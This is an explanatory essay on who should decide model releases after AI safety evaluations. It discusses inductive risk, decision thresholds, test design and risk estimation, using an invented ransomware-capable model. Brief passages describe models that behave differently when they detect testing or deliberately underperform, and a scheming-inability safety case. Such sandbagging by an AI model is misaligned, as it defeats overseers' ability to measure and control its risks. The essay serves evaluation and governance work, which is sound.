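# Who should make accept-or-reject decisions in AI safety evaluations of deployment risk

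## From a safety test to a release decision

An AI safety evaluation assesses the harm that an AI model could do. A release decision is the choice of whether to put that model to use, for whom, and under what conditions. AI companies evaluate their most capable models before release, and outside organisations and government institutes also evaluate some of them. Going from a test result to a release decision requires several judgments, and different people can make them.

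An evaluator is a person or body that tests an AI system or assesses its risk. Some evaluators work for the company that built the model. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. But in November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its models, records and staff.

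A decision maker is the person or body with the authority to release, restrict, delay or refuse a model. Usually this is the company. Even a government-backed evaluator can lack that authority. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the most capable models for three years, but its staff write in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they do not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

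Companies often deploy a model internally, for use by their own staff and systems, before releasing it to the public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is often true of the most advanced systems, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public releases. The two uses carry different dangers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* pairs internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour, and external deployment with protection against misuse at scale. A company therefore faces at least two release decisions for most models, and an evaluator who starts just before the public launch is too late to inform the first.

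### One model, six steps

Larch is an invented model that writes and repairs software well. Its developer worries that criminals could use it for ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. The release decision involves six steps: a test score, a claim about what the model can do, a probability of harm, a judgment on whether the risk is acceptable, a recommendation, and a binding decision. The figures in this example are illustrative.

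The evaluators build 40 simulated small-business office networks and instruct Larch to break in and encrypt the files. Larch succeeds on 26, while the company's previous model succeeded on 9. The test score of 26 out of 40 records only what happened in one set of trials with particular tools, prompts and time limits. If the evaluators report "fail", they are also relying on a pass mark that somebody had to choose.

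Other tests involve people. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of what someone can do with those outputs. In an uplift study, an example of the second kind, testers attempt a task with and without the model, and the evaluator compares the results. Such studies come closer to measuring the harm people could do with a model, but differences between participants can outweigh the model's effect. CSET cites a 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest on planning biological attacks, in which participants' expertise was more likely than access to a language model to affect the quality of a plan.

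The evaluators' capability claim, based on the score, is that Larch, operated by a novice, can carry out a ransomware attack on a poorly defended small business from start to finish. The claim covers thousands of networks that nobody tested, so it could overstate or understate Larch's ability. The simulated networks had no security staff watching them, which makes Larch look more capable. But the evaluators may also have missed the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability, and some models behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and behaviour in the world. In one of its examples, language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points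 more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

Sometimes evaluators can only report that they have failed to rule a capability out. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

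Many companies act directly on the capability claim. They set capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, and require safeguards when a model reaches one. In a recent case described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company announced on September 1, 2026 that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards, although the threshold does not include an estimate of how likely it is that anyone will be harmed.

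A probability of harm does give this information, and to estimate one the evaluators have to look beyond the model. For Larch, they estimate a 12% chance that, within a year of an unrestricted public release, criminals using it will cause at least $1 billion in ransomware losses that would not otherwise have occurred. The probability would be different for a period of a month or a threshold of $1 million. Because the estimate counts only losses that would not otherwise have occurred, it measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

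Evaluators can't infer any of this from forty simulated networks. Ziosi and colleagues sketch the kind of reasoning required. In their example, a moderately resourced gang uses AI to harvest the email addresses of small firms, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. Each task now takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. To quantify that chain for Larch, the evaluators need to know how many gangs would try, how well small firms defend themselves, and what the gangs could do with their existing tools. Two evaluators could agree on the score and the capability claim, yet one could put the probability at 4% and the other at 20%.

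Whether a 12% risk is too high depends on the acceptable risk, which is the level a decision maker will tolerate, given the benefits and who bears the harm. Choosing that level involves a value judgment, so the estimate alone cannot settle the question. Suppose the company had already decided to accept at most a 3% chance of losses on this scale. That limit is a risk threshold, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm, and Larch exceeds it. An evaluator can make this comparison without having chosen the limit.

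The company now adds safeguards that block requests that look like preparation for an intrusion and monitor accounts for signs of criminal use. The evaluators attack these defences, find some weaknesses, and revise their estimate of the chance of harm to between 1% and 5%. Somebody still has to accept this residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In the University of York's *Risk acceptance*, guidance on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, that duty falls to whoever approves the system's operation.

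The 3% limit falls inside the new range. A company could decide by the midpoint alone, or it could insist on a safety margin and require the whole range to fall below the limit. It also has to decide whether Larch is acceptable overall if, for example, the ransomware risk is acceptable but the risk of help with biological weapons is not. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the unresolved problems, noting that companies' safety frameworks tend to treat each risk separately and leave the rule for combining them unstated or missing.

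A recommendation turns the judgment into advice. The evaluators might write, "Give Larch to 200 vetted security firms now, and wait three months before offering it to the public." This advice depends on things that a probability of ransomware losses leaves out, such as the good those firms could do with Larch and what three more months of testing might reveal. The decision maker may reject the advice. Under Microsoft's framework, for example, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, executives receive a recommendation on deployment along with the capability assessments, and they make the final decision on whether to approve it.

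The binding decision adds the authority to determine how and when the model is released. Larch's chief executive agrees to the vetted release but shortens the wait to six weeks. The evidence has not changed, and the evaluators may think six weeks is reckless, but engineers still open access on the date the chief executive chose.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) divides the process in much the same places. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories commit to testing the model, modelling how harm could occur, estimating the probability and severity of that harm, determining whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin included, and only then deciding whether to proceed. The Code has no separate recommendation step between the last two. But signatories must report to the EU's AI Office how they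 made the decision, and whether and how input from independent outside evaluators informed it.

### Safety cases

A company can also gather much of this reasoning into a safety case, a document that gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For Larch, the main claim might be that the model is acceptably safe when used by vetted security firms. The test results, the trials of the safeguards and the estimate of residual risk would each support part of the argument. Calling the model "acceptably safe" is a judgment about how much risk to accept, so anyone who writes or endorses the safety case is doing more than reporting a probability.

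Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long experience with such documents, while AI companies have little. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation will be hard. OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation before a company continues certain training runs, which would put a decision point well before any release.

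A safety case does not by itself show how anyone reached a decision. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming (covertly pursuing their own aims) and cited it in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell from the company's published documents whether the safety case had played a part in the decision to deploy the model or was a piece of research.

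### What a decision maker can choose

Few of these decisions are a simple yes or no. Larch's company could release the model to everyone, release it with added safeguards, admit only vetted customers, open access in stages, keep the model for its own staff, wait for more evidence, or abandon it. The Code of Practice also applies after launch. If a risk turns out to be unacceptable, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risk before going further. Bengio and colleagues summarise a graded scheme used by the Korean company Naver. Naver deploys low-risk systems and monitors them. Where it has identified a risk, it either limits the system to authorised users or withholds it until further safety measures are in place, depending on the use. It does not deploy high-risk systems.

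For AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, the choices also include how much the system may do by itself. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists deploying or blocking an agent, raising or lowering its autonomy, sending its work to a human for review, and rolling back a recent change.

Because the chief executive is choosing among seven courses of action, a single probability for "releasing Larch" is of limited use. Evaluators need to supply separate estimates for unrestricted release (12%), release with safeguards (1% to 5%), and release to the vetted firms alone (say, under 0.5%). Test results can also shape the options. In GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, Duan, Kara and colleagues describe evaluations before deployment as informing the conditions of release and the design of safeguards. If evaluators find that most of Larch's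 successful attacks began with phishing messages, the company knows to block requests for those first.

### Three arrangements

An evaluator could stop after any of these steps. Some publish scores and let others interpret them, and some stop at a capability claim. The dispute over the evaluator's proper role begins once the probability of harm has been estimated, and it is among three arrangements. Each could apply to a company's own staff or to outsiders.

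The evaluator may report only probabilities. Larch's evaluators would give their three estimates, with the evidence and uncertainties, without recommending an option. The argument for this approach is that it leaves the decision about how much risk to take with the people who have the authority to make it and must answer for the result.

Or the evaluator may also make a recommendation, advising the vetted release and the three-month wait, which the chief executive can still overrule. The case for this is that evaluators know the weaknesses of their own evidence better than anyone, and an executive is less likely to misread "do not release this yet" than a range of percentages.

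Under the strongest arrangement, the evaluator holds a veto. The company cannot release Larch without the evaluator's consent, but it may still hold back a model that the evaluator would allow. The reason for a veto is that a company that profits from a release has a motive to read uncertain evidence in its own favour, and a veto lets someone without that motive stop the release.

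## Why calling a model safe enough involves a value judgment

An evaluator who reports only probabilities is supposed to let someone else decide how much risk to take. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether an evaluator can avoid that decision. Their dispute is about inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel coined in 1965 for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the harm that each error would cause.

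### The argument from error

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that values belong to the method of science itself, so even a scientist who does everything properly makes ethical judgments. This claim goes further than pointing out that scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices. A critic can reply to those points that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that a prejudiced scientist is doing the work badly.

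Richard Rudner argues that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of "bad". We demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

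A researcher who tests at the 5% significance level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The usual levels, 5%, 1% and 0.3%, have no rigid theoretical justification, according to a textbook Rudner quotes. He also wonders what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists required before the first atomic detonation, and whether they ever put the question to themselves that way.

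His argument best fits claims like "Larch is safe enough to release", because "enough" already refers to a tolerable chance of error. A developer might release a spelling checker on evidence far too weak to justify releasing a model that can break into office networks.

### Accepting a claim without acting on it

One way to resist the conclusion is to separate believing from doing. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1960, reprinted 1984), the philosopher Isaac Levi agreed that scientists accept hypotheses but denied that they need moral values to do so. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) explains Levi's case that a person can accept a hypothesis without a practical aim, and then there is no particular mistake whose seriousness needs weighing. Scientists do need some minimum probability for acceptance, but the shared standards of inference in their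 field could supply it. Levi granted that committing oneself to those standards may be a value judgment, but argued that a scientist who has made the commitment needs no further ones. In 1960 he left open whether the standards would give every investigator the same minimum.

Audi defends the separation, writing that "one may embrace before one is ready to trust." In the drug example, a scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, plan further tests, and still refuse to support its general use.

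A fixed standard of evidence works for some claims in an AI evaluation. Evaluators could agree to require 95% confidence before stating that Larch can encrypt the files on an undefended network, and apply that standard without thinking about ransomware victims. This doesn't work for "safe enough to release", because that claim is about what to do, and nobody can sensibly accept it while thinking that the release would be too dangerous. Levi therefore limits the reach of the argument from error, but the argument still applies to the claim that matters most for a release decision.

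Accepting a hypothesis also discards information about how likely it is to be false. Audi describes the lottery paradox, in which someone accepts any hypothesis with a probability of at least 99.9%. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, this person believes that each ticket will lose and also that one of them will win. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it accepted 1,000 independent deployments as harmless because each had a 99.9% chance of being so. If it then ignored the remaining 0.1% for each deployment, it would miss the 63% chance that at least one of them does harm.

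### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from the argument from error. He reasoned that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them.

Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Laboratory tests give some probability that the batch contains no active virus. A physician wants to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The veterinarian could reasonably go ahead at a probability too low for the physician. A scientist who pronounces the batch acceptable, or unacceptable, for all purposes will mislead one of them. Always using the strictest standard does not help, since the veterinarian would then discard vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey would have the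 scientist give both the same probability and let each decide.

Readers of a report on Larch could also include the company deciding whether its own staff should use the model, a hospital thinking of buying access, and an insurer setting a premium. They stand to gain and lose different things, so a plain verdict of "safe" would suit only some of them.

But Jeffrey mentions a second solution, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each use. He also concedes that in industrial quality control the context often makes clear which action is at stake. The same can be true of a release decision. "Larch is safe enough for 200 vetted security firms" specifies the action and the users, so the confusion between child and monkey doesn't arise. Jeffrey's reasoning is therefore stronger against a general certificate of safety than against a recommendation on one release. An evaluator who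 makes such a recommendation still has to know whose gains and losses to count.

### A rule for the decision

Jeffrey also shows how a decision maker can combine a probability with gains and losses. Suppose a skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, and values skating at 1, getting wet at −1, and staying ashore at 0. Weighting the first two values by the 4-to-1 odds gives 4 for skating and −1 for getting wet. The total is 3, which is more than the 0 for staying ashore, so the skater should try the ice. Jeffrey calls the rule of choosing the action with the greatest expected value the Bayes criterion.

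A release decision can take the same form. Let p be the probability that release causes a stated harm, B the benefit if it goes well, and L the loss if it causes the harm. Holding the model back counts as zero. The expected value of release is then

(1 − p) × B − p × L

which is above zero when B is greater than p × (B + L). Release is therefore worthwhile when

**p < B / (B + L)**

The highest acceptable probability of harm depends only on the ratio of the loss if the model causes harm to the benefit if it doesn't. If the loss and benefit are equal, the limit is 50%. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the limit is 10%.

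Suppose Larch's evaluators estimate a 0.05% chance that the vetted release leads to a nationwide ransomware attack on hospitals, and the chief executive and the head of safety both accept this figure. The chief executive considers such an attack 999 times as bad as the release would be good, so L = 999B and the limit is B/(1,000B), or 0.1%. The head of safety gives more weight to the patients who would die and sets L at 9,999B, which makes the limit 0.01%.

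Releasing Larch has an expected gain of about half of B by the chief executive's values and an expected loss of about four times B by the head of safety's, so the chief executive should release it and the head of safety should hold it back. Neither has misread the evidence, and further tests that confirmed the 0.05% figure would not change either one's decision. They could make progress only by discussing how bad the attack would be compared with what the security firms would gain.

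### What the rule leaves out

The formula doesn't account for who gains and who loses. Suppose the full loss is 999B, but the company expects to pay only a tenth of it because most victims will never sue. If the company counts only its own costs and keeps the whole benefit, its limit rises from 0.1% to about 1%. An evaluator can report the same probability to the company and the hospitals, but that probability doesn't determine which limit should apply.

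Counting "hold back" as zero also simplifies the choice. If criminals already have rival models and defenders need Larch to keep up, holding it back does harm. If that harm is C, the limit becomes (B + C)/(B + L). With L at 999B and C equal to B, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

The rule also compares releasing now with never releasing. At a probability of 0.05%, the chief executive values immediate release at half of B. If three more months of testing would reveal for certain whether the attack would follow, and the delay reduced the benefit by a tenth, waiting would be worth about 0.9B. Real tests are never that conclusive, but the example shows why a probability below the limit does not make immediate release the best choice.

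Irreversible harm raises a similar problem. A decision maker can give such harm a larger L, but the formula has no separate term for losing the chance to correct a mistake. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's files, for example, a company can't recall the model the way it could shut off access to one running on its own servers.

Some people reject expected value as a guide to decisions. Jeffrey discusses the minimax rule, which favours the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of release is −L and the worst outcome of holding back is zero, so someone who strictly follows minimax would withhold the model however small p is. Jeffrey thinks this is far too pessimistic as a general policy. He grants that maximum caution is sometimes right, but admits that he has no account of when. Choosing between these rules means choosing an attitude to risk, and test results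 don't determine which attitude to choose.

### Is a probability already a verdict?

This assumes that evaluators can supply p without making a value judgment of their own. Rudner anticipated the proposal three years before Jeffrey published it. He argued that determining that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, so if accepting hypotheses requires value judgments, reporting probabilities does too.

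Jeffrey answered that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. Yet he counted the objection among the most serious against his view, and wrote that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also acknowledged that no satisfactory theory explained how evidence fixes a probability, and that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. He insisted only that these problems could not vindicate the older view that scientists accept hypotheses.

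His answer works for private belief. A person can be very confident that the ice will hold without deciding to accept a further hypothesis about that confidence. But an evaluator writing a report has to choose what to put in it. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, rebuilds Rudner's reply around this difference between private and public decisions. A scientific adviser has to express beliefs on whatever scale the report uses, and Steele argues that for practical reasons this conversion involves value judgments.

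Suppose the form for Larch offers three bands: below 0.1%, from 0.1% to 1%, and above 1%. An evaluator's best guess is 0.08%, but 0.2% seems quite plausible. The chief executive, whose limit is 0.1%, will release the model if the evaluator ticks the lowest band and hold it back if the evaluator ticks the middle one. Either answer is honest, and the choice between them depends partly on whether the evaluator would rather cause a needless delay or a false reassurance.

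A finer scale makes the problem smaller. If the evaluators can report a range of 0.02% to 0.08%, the whole range lies between the two executives' limits, so the chief executive will favour release and the head of safety will oppose it wherever in the range the truth lies. The evaluators still have to judge how wide to make the range. That judgment matters when the uncertainty spans someone's limit, but here a slightly different width would change neither executive's mind.

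Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, wants to keep moral and political values out of scientific findings because he thinks legitimate democratic institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. He accepts that scientists who must answer yes or no under uncertainty have to make value judgments, but argues that they can avoid this by hedging. They can report a range, repeat the analysis under several models, say that an outcome is possible, or state what follows from a certain assumption. His example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. They can say when they barely understand a process, report only its direction or order of magnitude when that is all they know, and give a full probability distribution only when a statistical analysis or a formal survey of experts supports one.

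The philosopher Heather Douglas replied to this kind of defence in 2009 that even a statement of uncertainty can be mistaken, so a scientist must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz quotes her reply and answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic", which policymakers rely on without questioning it.

Betz is right that evaluators can often find a claim that is beyond serious doubt. "We could not rule out that Larch would help a novice" may be one, but it is nearly useless to a chief executive because it is true whether the danger is trivial or enormous. Each hedge makes a claim less likely to be wrong but also less informative. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much to hedge, knowing that too little may mislead the decision maker and too much may leave out a warning that could have prevented harm. Betz acknowledges the worry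 that very careful advice could be ignored or lead to worse decisions, though he notes that critics have offered little detailed evidence for it. Hedging can thus greatly reduce the value judgment in a report, but it makes the report less useful. *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'* (Stamenkovic, 2024) takes a similar but more modest position, aiming to minimise the influence of outside values on which claims scientists accept without trying to exclude it.

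### Choices made earlier in a study

A careful final report can't undo everything done earlier in a study. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applies the argument from error to that earlier laboratory work, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats.

The researchers first had to choose a significance level. A stricter level produces fewer false positives, in which a harmless dose looks dangerous, but more false negatives, in which a dangerous dose looks harmless. False positives tend to lead to excessive regulation, which costs industry money, while false negatives tend to lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. Using larger groups of animals would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

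Pathologists then had to decide which rats had tumours. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of rat liver in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and the three readings gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its regulation after their reading. Pathologists will underestimate the danger if they call every borderline growth harmless and exaggerate it if they call every one cancerous. Hiding the dose from them would not have solved this, because they could see the liver damage from higher doses under the microscope.

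Finally, scientists had to interpret the results. Some assumed that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, while others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. With 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a 1% rise in cancer, so the data did not show which assumption was right. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

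These cases also give Douglas an answer to Jeffrey. An official who receives a probability of cancer never sees the borderline slides and cannot weigh the errors that went into it, so if the pathologists don't consider those errors, nobody will. But Douglas does not count values as evidence, since wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. In her account, values matter because mistakes have consequences, so values make almost no difference where there is almost no chance of a mistake.

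Betz would want the scientists to report the results under every reading of the slides and both assumptions about dose. That is good practice for any disagreement they have noticed.

Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, suggests further limits on what such cases prove. Defenders of Jeffrey's view can agree that values influence what scientists investigate, and so what evidence exists, because they deny only that values should influence how the existing evidence bears on a hypothesis. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, similarly defines the ideal of value-free science to allow outside values in choosing a topic. Scientists can also correct for a known bias, just as a doctor can account for a medical test's tendency to give false positives when estimating the chance of disease.

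Correction is harder when a result depends on a long series of choices. Parker discusses an argument by the philosopher Eric Winsberg about climate models, which many scientists build over decades. Nobody can work out how each of their choices should alter the final probability. Winsberg infers that social values unavoidably influence the result. Parker thinks he exaggerates, because modellers often choose for practical reasons, such as already having code for one process but not another.

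### Value judgments in AI test design

AI evaluators make the same kinds of choices. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list ways in which a model could cause harm, design smaller tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to complete them. If the model fails, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. The paper doesn't use the term "inductive risk", but it identifies several assumptions behind that inference. If any of them is wrong, evaluators could clear a dangerous model.

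Evaluators first choose which threats to test for. If Larch's evaluators test for ransomware but never consider attacks on water supplies, they could miss the greater danger. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model acting on its own may find routes to harm that no human thought of. But adding more tests also makes it more likely that a harmless model will fail one. If evaluators run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

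Success at the stand-in tasks can exaggerate the danger, as with Larch's unguarded offices. Failure is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the stand-in task before it can do the dangerous one. A model that finds another route to the same harm could fail every test and still be dangerous.

Evaluators also decide how hard to try to bring out a model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that weak effort produces false negatives. They suggest that when the worry is misuse, evaluators may need more access than the public will have, including versions of the model without safety training. This access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger, but it may also reveal abilities that ordinary users could never reach. The number of trials also matters. If Larch had failed on all 40 networks, its true success rate could still have been as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence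 level. Whether to test on 400 networks instead depends on how much harm a 7% success rate could do.

Setting the pass mark involves the most visible trade-off, between rejecting tolerable models and accepting dangerous ones. Suppose a model that can break into 30% of such networks is tolerable and one that can break into 50% is dangerous. In a test on 40 networks, chance alone will sometimes make the tolerable model look dangerous or the dangerous one look tolerable.

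| Evaluators raise the alarm at | Chance of a false alarm (true rate 30%) | Chance of missing the danger (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 successes or more | 30% | 2% |
| 16 successes or more | 12% | 8% |
| 18 successes or more | 3% | 21% |

No row is the scientifically correct one. An evaluator who worries more about a wave of ransomware will prefer to set the alarm at 14 successes, and one who worries more about keeping a useful tool from hospitals will prefer 18. Testing on 160 networks with the alarm set at 64 successes would bring both error rates below 1%, so paying for a larger test can avoid much of the dilemma.

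Somebody must also grade each attempt. Larch might encrypt half the files and then stop, or succeed only because the simulation crashed. A strict grader will record fewer successes than a lenient one, much as the pathologists differed over borderline growths. If evaluators know that an automated grader misses one success in five, they can correct a count of 24 to an estimated 30. If they don't know the error rate, they have to decide whether they would rather risk counting too many successes or too few.

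Some of these choices don't reflect anyone's values. As with the climate models, evaluators might use 40 office networks because a colleague had already built them. The choice still affects which errors are likely, and a decision maker who doesn't know about it can't take it into account.

Rudner thought that scientists should make their value judgments openly, because ignoring them leaves them to intuition and accident. Barnett and Thiergart would similarly require AI developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. They also propose that regulators could stop the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and so treats a missed danger as much worse than a needless delay. The formula supports them if L is large enough, but someone who expects great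 medical benefits from the same system could agree about every test result and still put the burden elsewhere.

Openness helps with some of these choices more than others. If Larch's evaluators publish the count of 26 successes and the error rates for each pass mark, a decision maker who disagrees with their pass mark can apply a different one. But nobody can use those results to assess a threat that the evaluators never tested.

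## How a probability of harm is estimated and reported

To estimate the probability of a harm, evaluators usually begin by describing how it would happen. Suppose Larch's evaluators now consider the threat they had left out, a criminal attack that cuts off a city's water. Criminals would have to attempt the attack, break into the utility's office network, move from there to the machines that control the pumps, and disrupt those machines for long enough to do damage. The evaluators estimate the probability of each stage separately and multiply the results. Incident records may show how often gangs attempt such attacks, and a test may show whether Larch can take over pump controls.

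Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year, and 1% succeed without Larch. That is 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years on average. If Larch raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected number rises to 0.3, so the model adds 0.1 successes a year, or one extra every ten years on average. Most successful attacks would do limited damage. If one in 50 costs at least $1 billion, Larch adds 0.002 such disasters a year. For an event this rare, that is nearly the same as adding a 0.2% chance of one each year.

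The probability at each stage has to assume that the attackers completed the earlier stages. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a six-step scenario in which a cybercrime group uses targeted phishing emails to get into the systems of a large American company. The scenario starts with the number of groups and their attempts, ends with the damage from each successful attack, and has three probabilities in between, each conditional on the steps before it. An evaluator who ignores the condition can count the same obstacle twice. If half of all attackers get into the office network and half of those reach the pumps, then 25% of all attackers reach the pumps. Multiplying that 25% by the 50% chance of getting into the office network would give 12.5%, half the correct figure.

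The stages also affect one another. If Larch makes these attacks look easier, more gangs will try. Thirty attempts a year at a 1.5% success rate produce 0.45 successes, which is 0.25 more than before. Either the extra attempts or the higher success rate alone would have added only 0.1, so evaluators who study the two effects separately will underestimate the total increase.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

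The figure of 20 attempts a year is an estimate. Suppose the evaluators are 90% confident that the number lies between 10 and 40, and 90% confident that Larch adds between 0.125 and 2 percentage points to the success rate. Their middle estimates are still 20 attempts and half a point. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range from 0.0125 to 0.8 extra successes a year. That range is too wide, because the two estimates are unlikely to be both far too high or both far too low.

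A Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing one value from each range, multiplying them, and repeating the process thousands of times. If the two quantities are independent and follow log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values, 90% of the results fall between about 0.02 and 0.5 extra successes a year. If the one-in-50 share is held fixed, Larch adds between 0.04 and 0.9 percentage points to the annual chance of a billion-dollar disaster.

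Half the results are below 0.2%, but a long tail of higher results raises the average to 0.31%. An evaluator who reports only "0.2%" leaves out that tail, which contributes most to the expected damage.

### What a test can contribute

A test score informs one or two of these stages and has its own uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, which is roughly the range of scores to expect if evaluators repeated the test with other, similar questions. ISED wants almost every evaluation to include such an interval, partly because another model that scores 87 may be no better.

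The interval does not measure the chance that anyone will come to harm. If the evaluators asked 10,000 questions and the model again got 83% right, the interval would shrink to between 82% and 84%, but they would have learned nothing about the other stages of the scenario. A narrow interval printed beside a claim about danger can make the claim look far better supported than it is.

Uplift studies come closer to what the scenario needs. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio is the success rate of people with the model divided by the success rate of people without it, or 1.5 in the water example. Nobody can ethically rehearse a real attack, so these studies also rely on stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and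 colleagues want researchers to show that performance on the stand-ins predicts performance on similar tasks before drawing conclusions about dangerous ones.

They also reverse the usual priorities of behavioural statistics because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. A study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. If it finds no significant difference, the researchers should not treat that as evidence of safety until a further test shows that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

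A model's failure is the hardest test result to turn into a probability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws on a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A risk estimate that used the 5% figure would have understated the later first-attempt success rate by a factor of 14, and a confidence interval around that figure would not have reflected the error.

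A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Evaluators can allow for this, but it weakens what they learn. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that Larch can take over pump controls, and that their tests would reveal the ability 80% of the time if Larch had it. Larch fails. The chance that it has the ability drops to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If they suspect that Larch can recognize the simulation, they might put the chance of revealing the ability at only 50%. The same failure would then leave an 18% chance that Larch has the ability. Running the test another 400 times would barely help, because a model that held back once would probably do so again. Barnett and Thiergart discuss further training as a way to make a model show what it can do. They think it might work for known kinds of attack, but researchers have no examples to train on for attacks that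 no human has devised.

### Asking experts

Many stages have neither a test nor a useful record, so evaluators ask experts in the field. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the organisation SaferAI, presents risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each risk model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The team first estimated these factors assuming AI gives attackers no real help. It then asked how they would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty.

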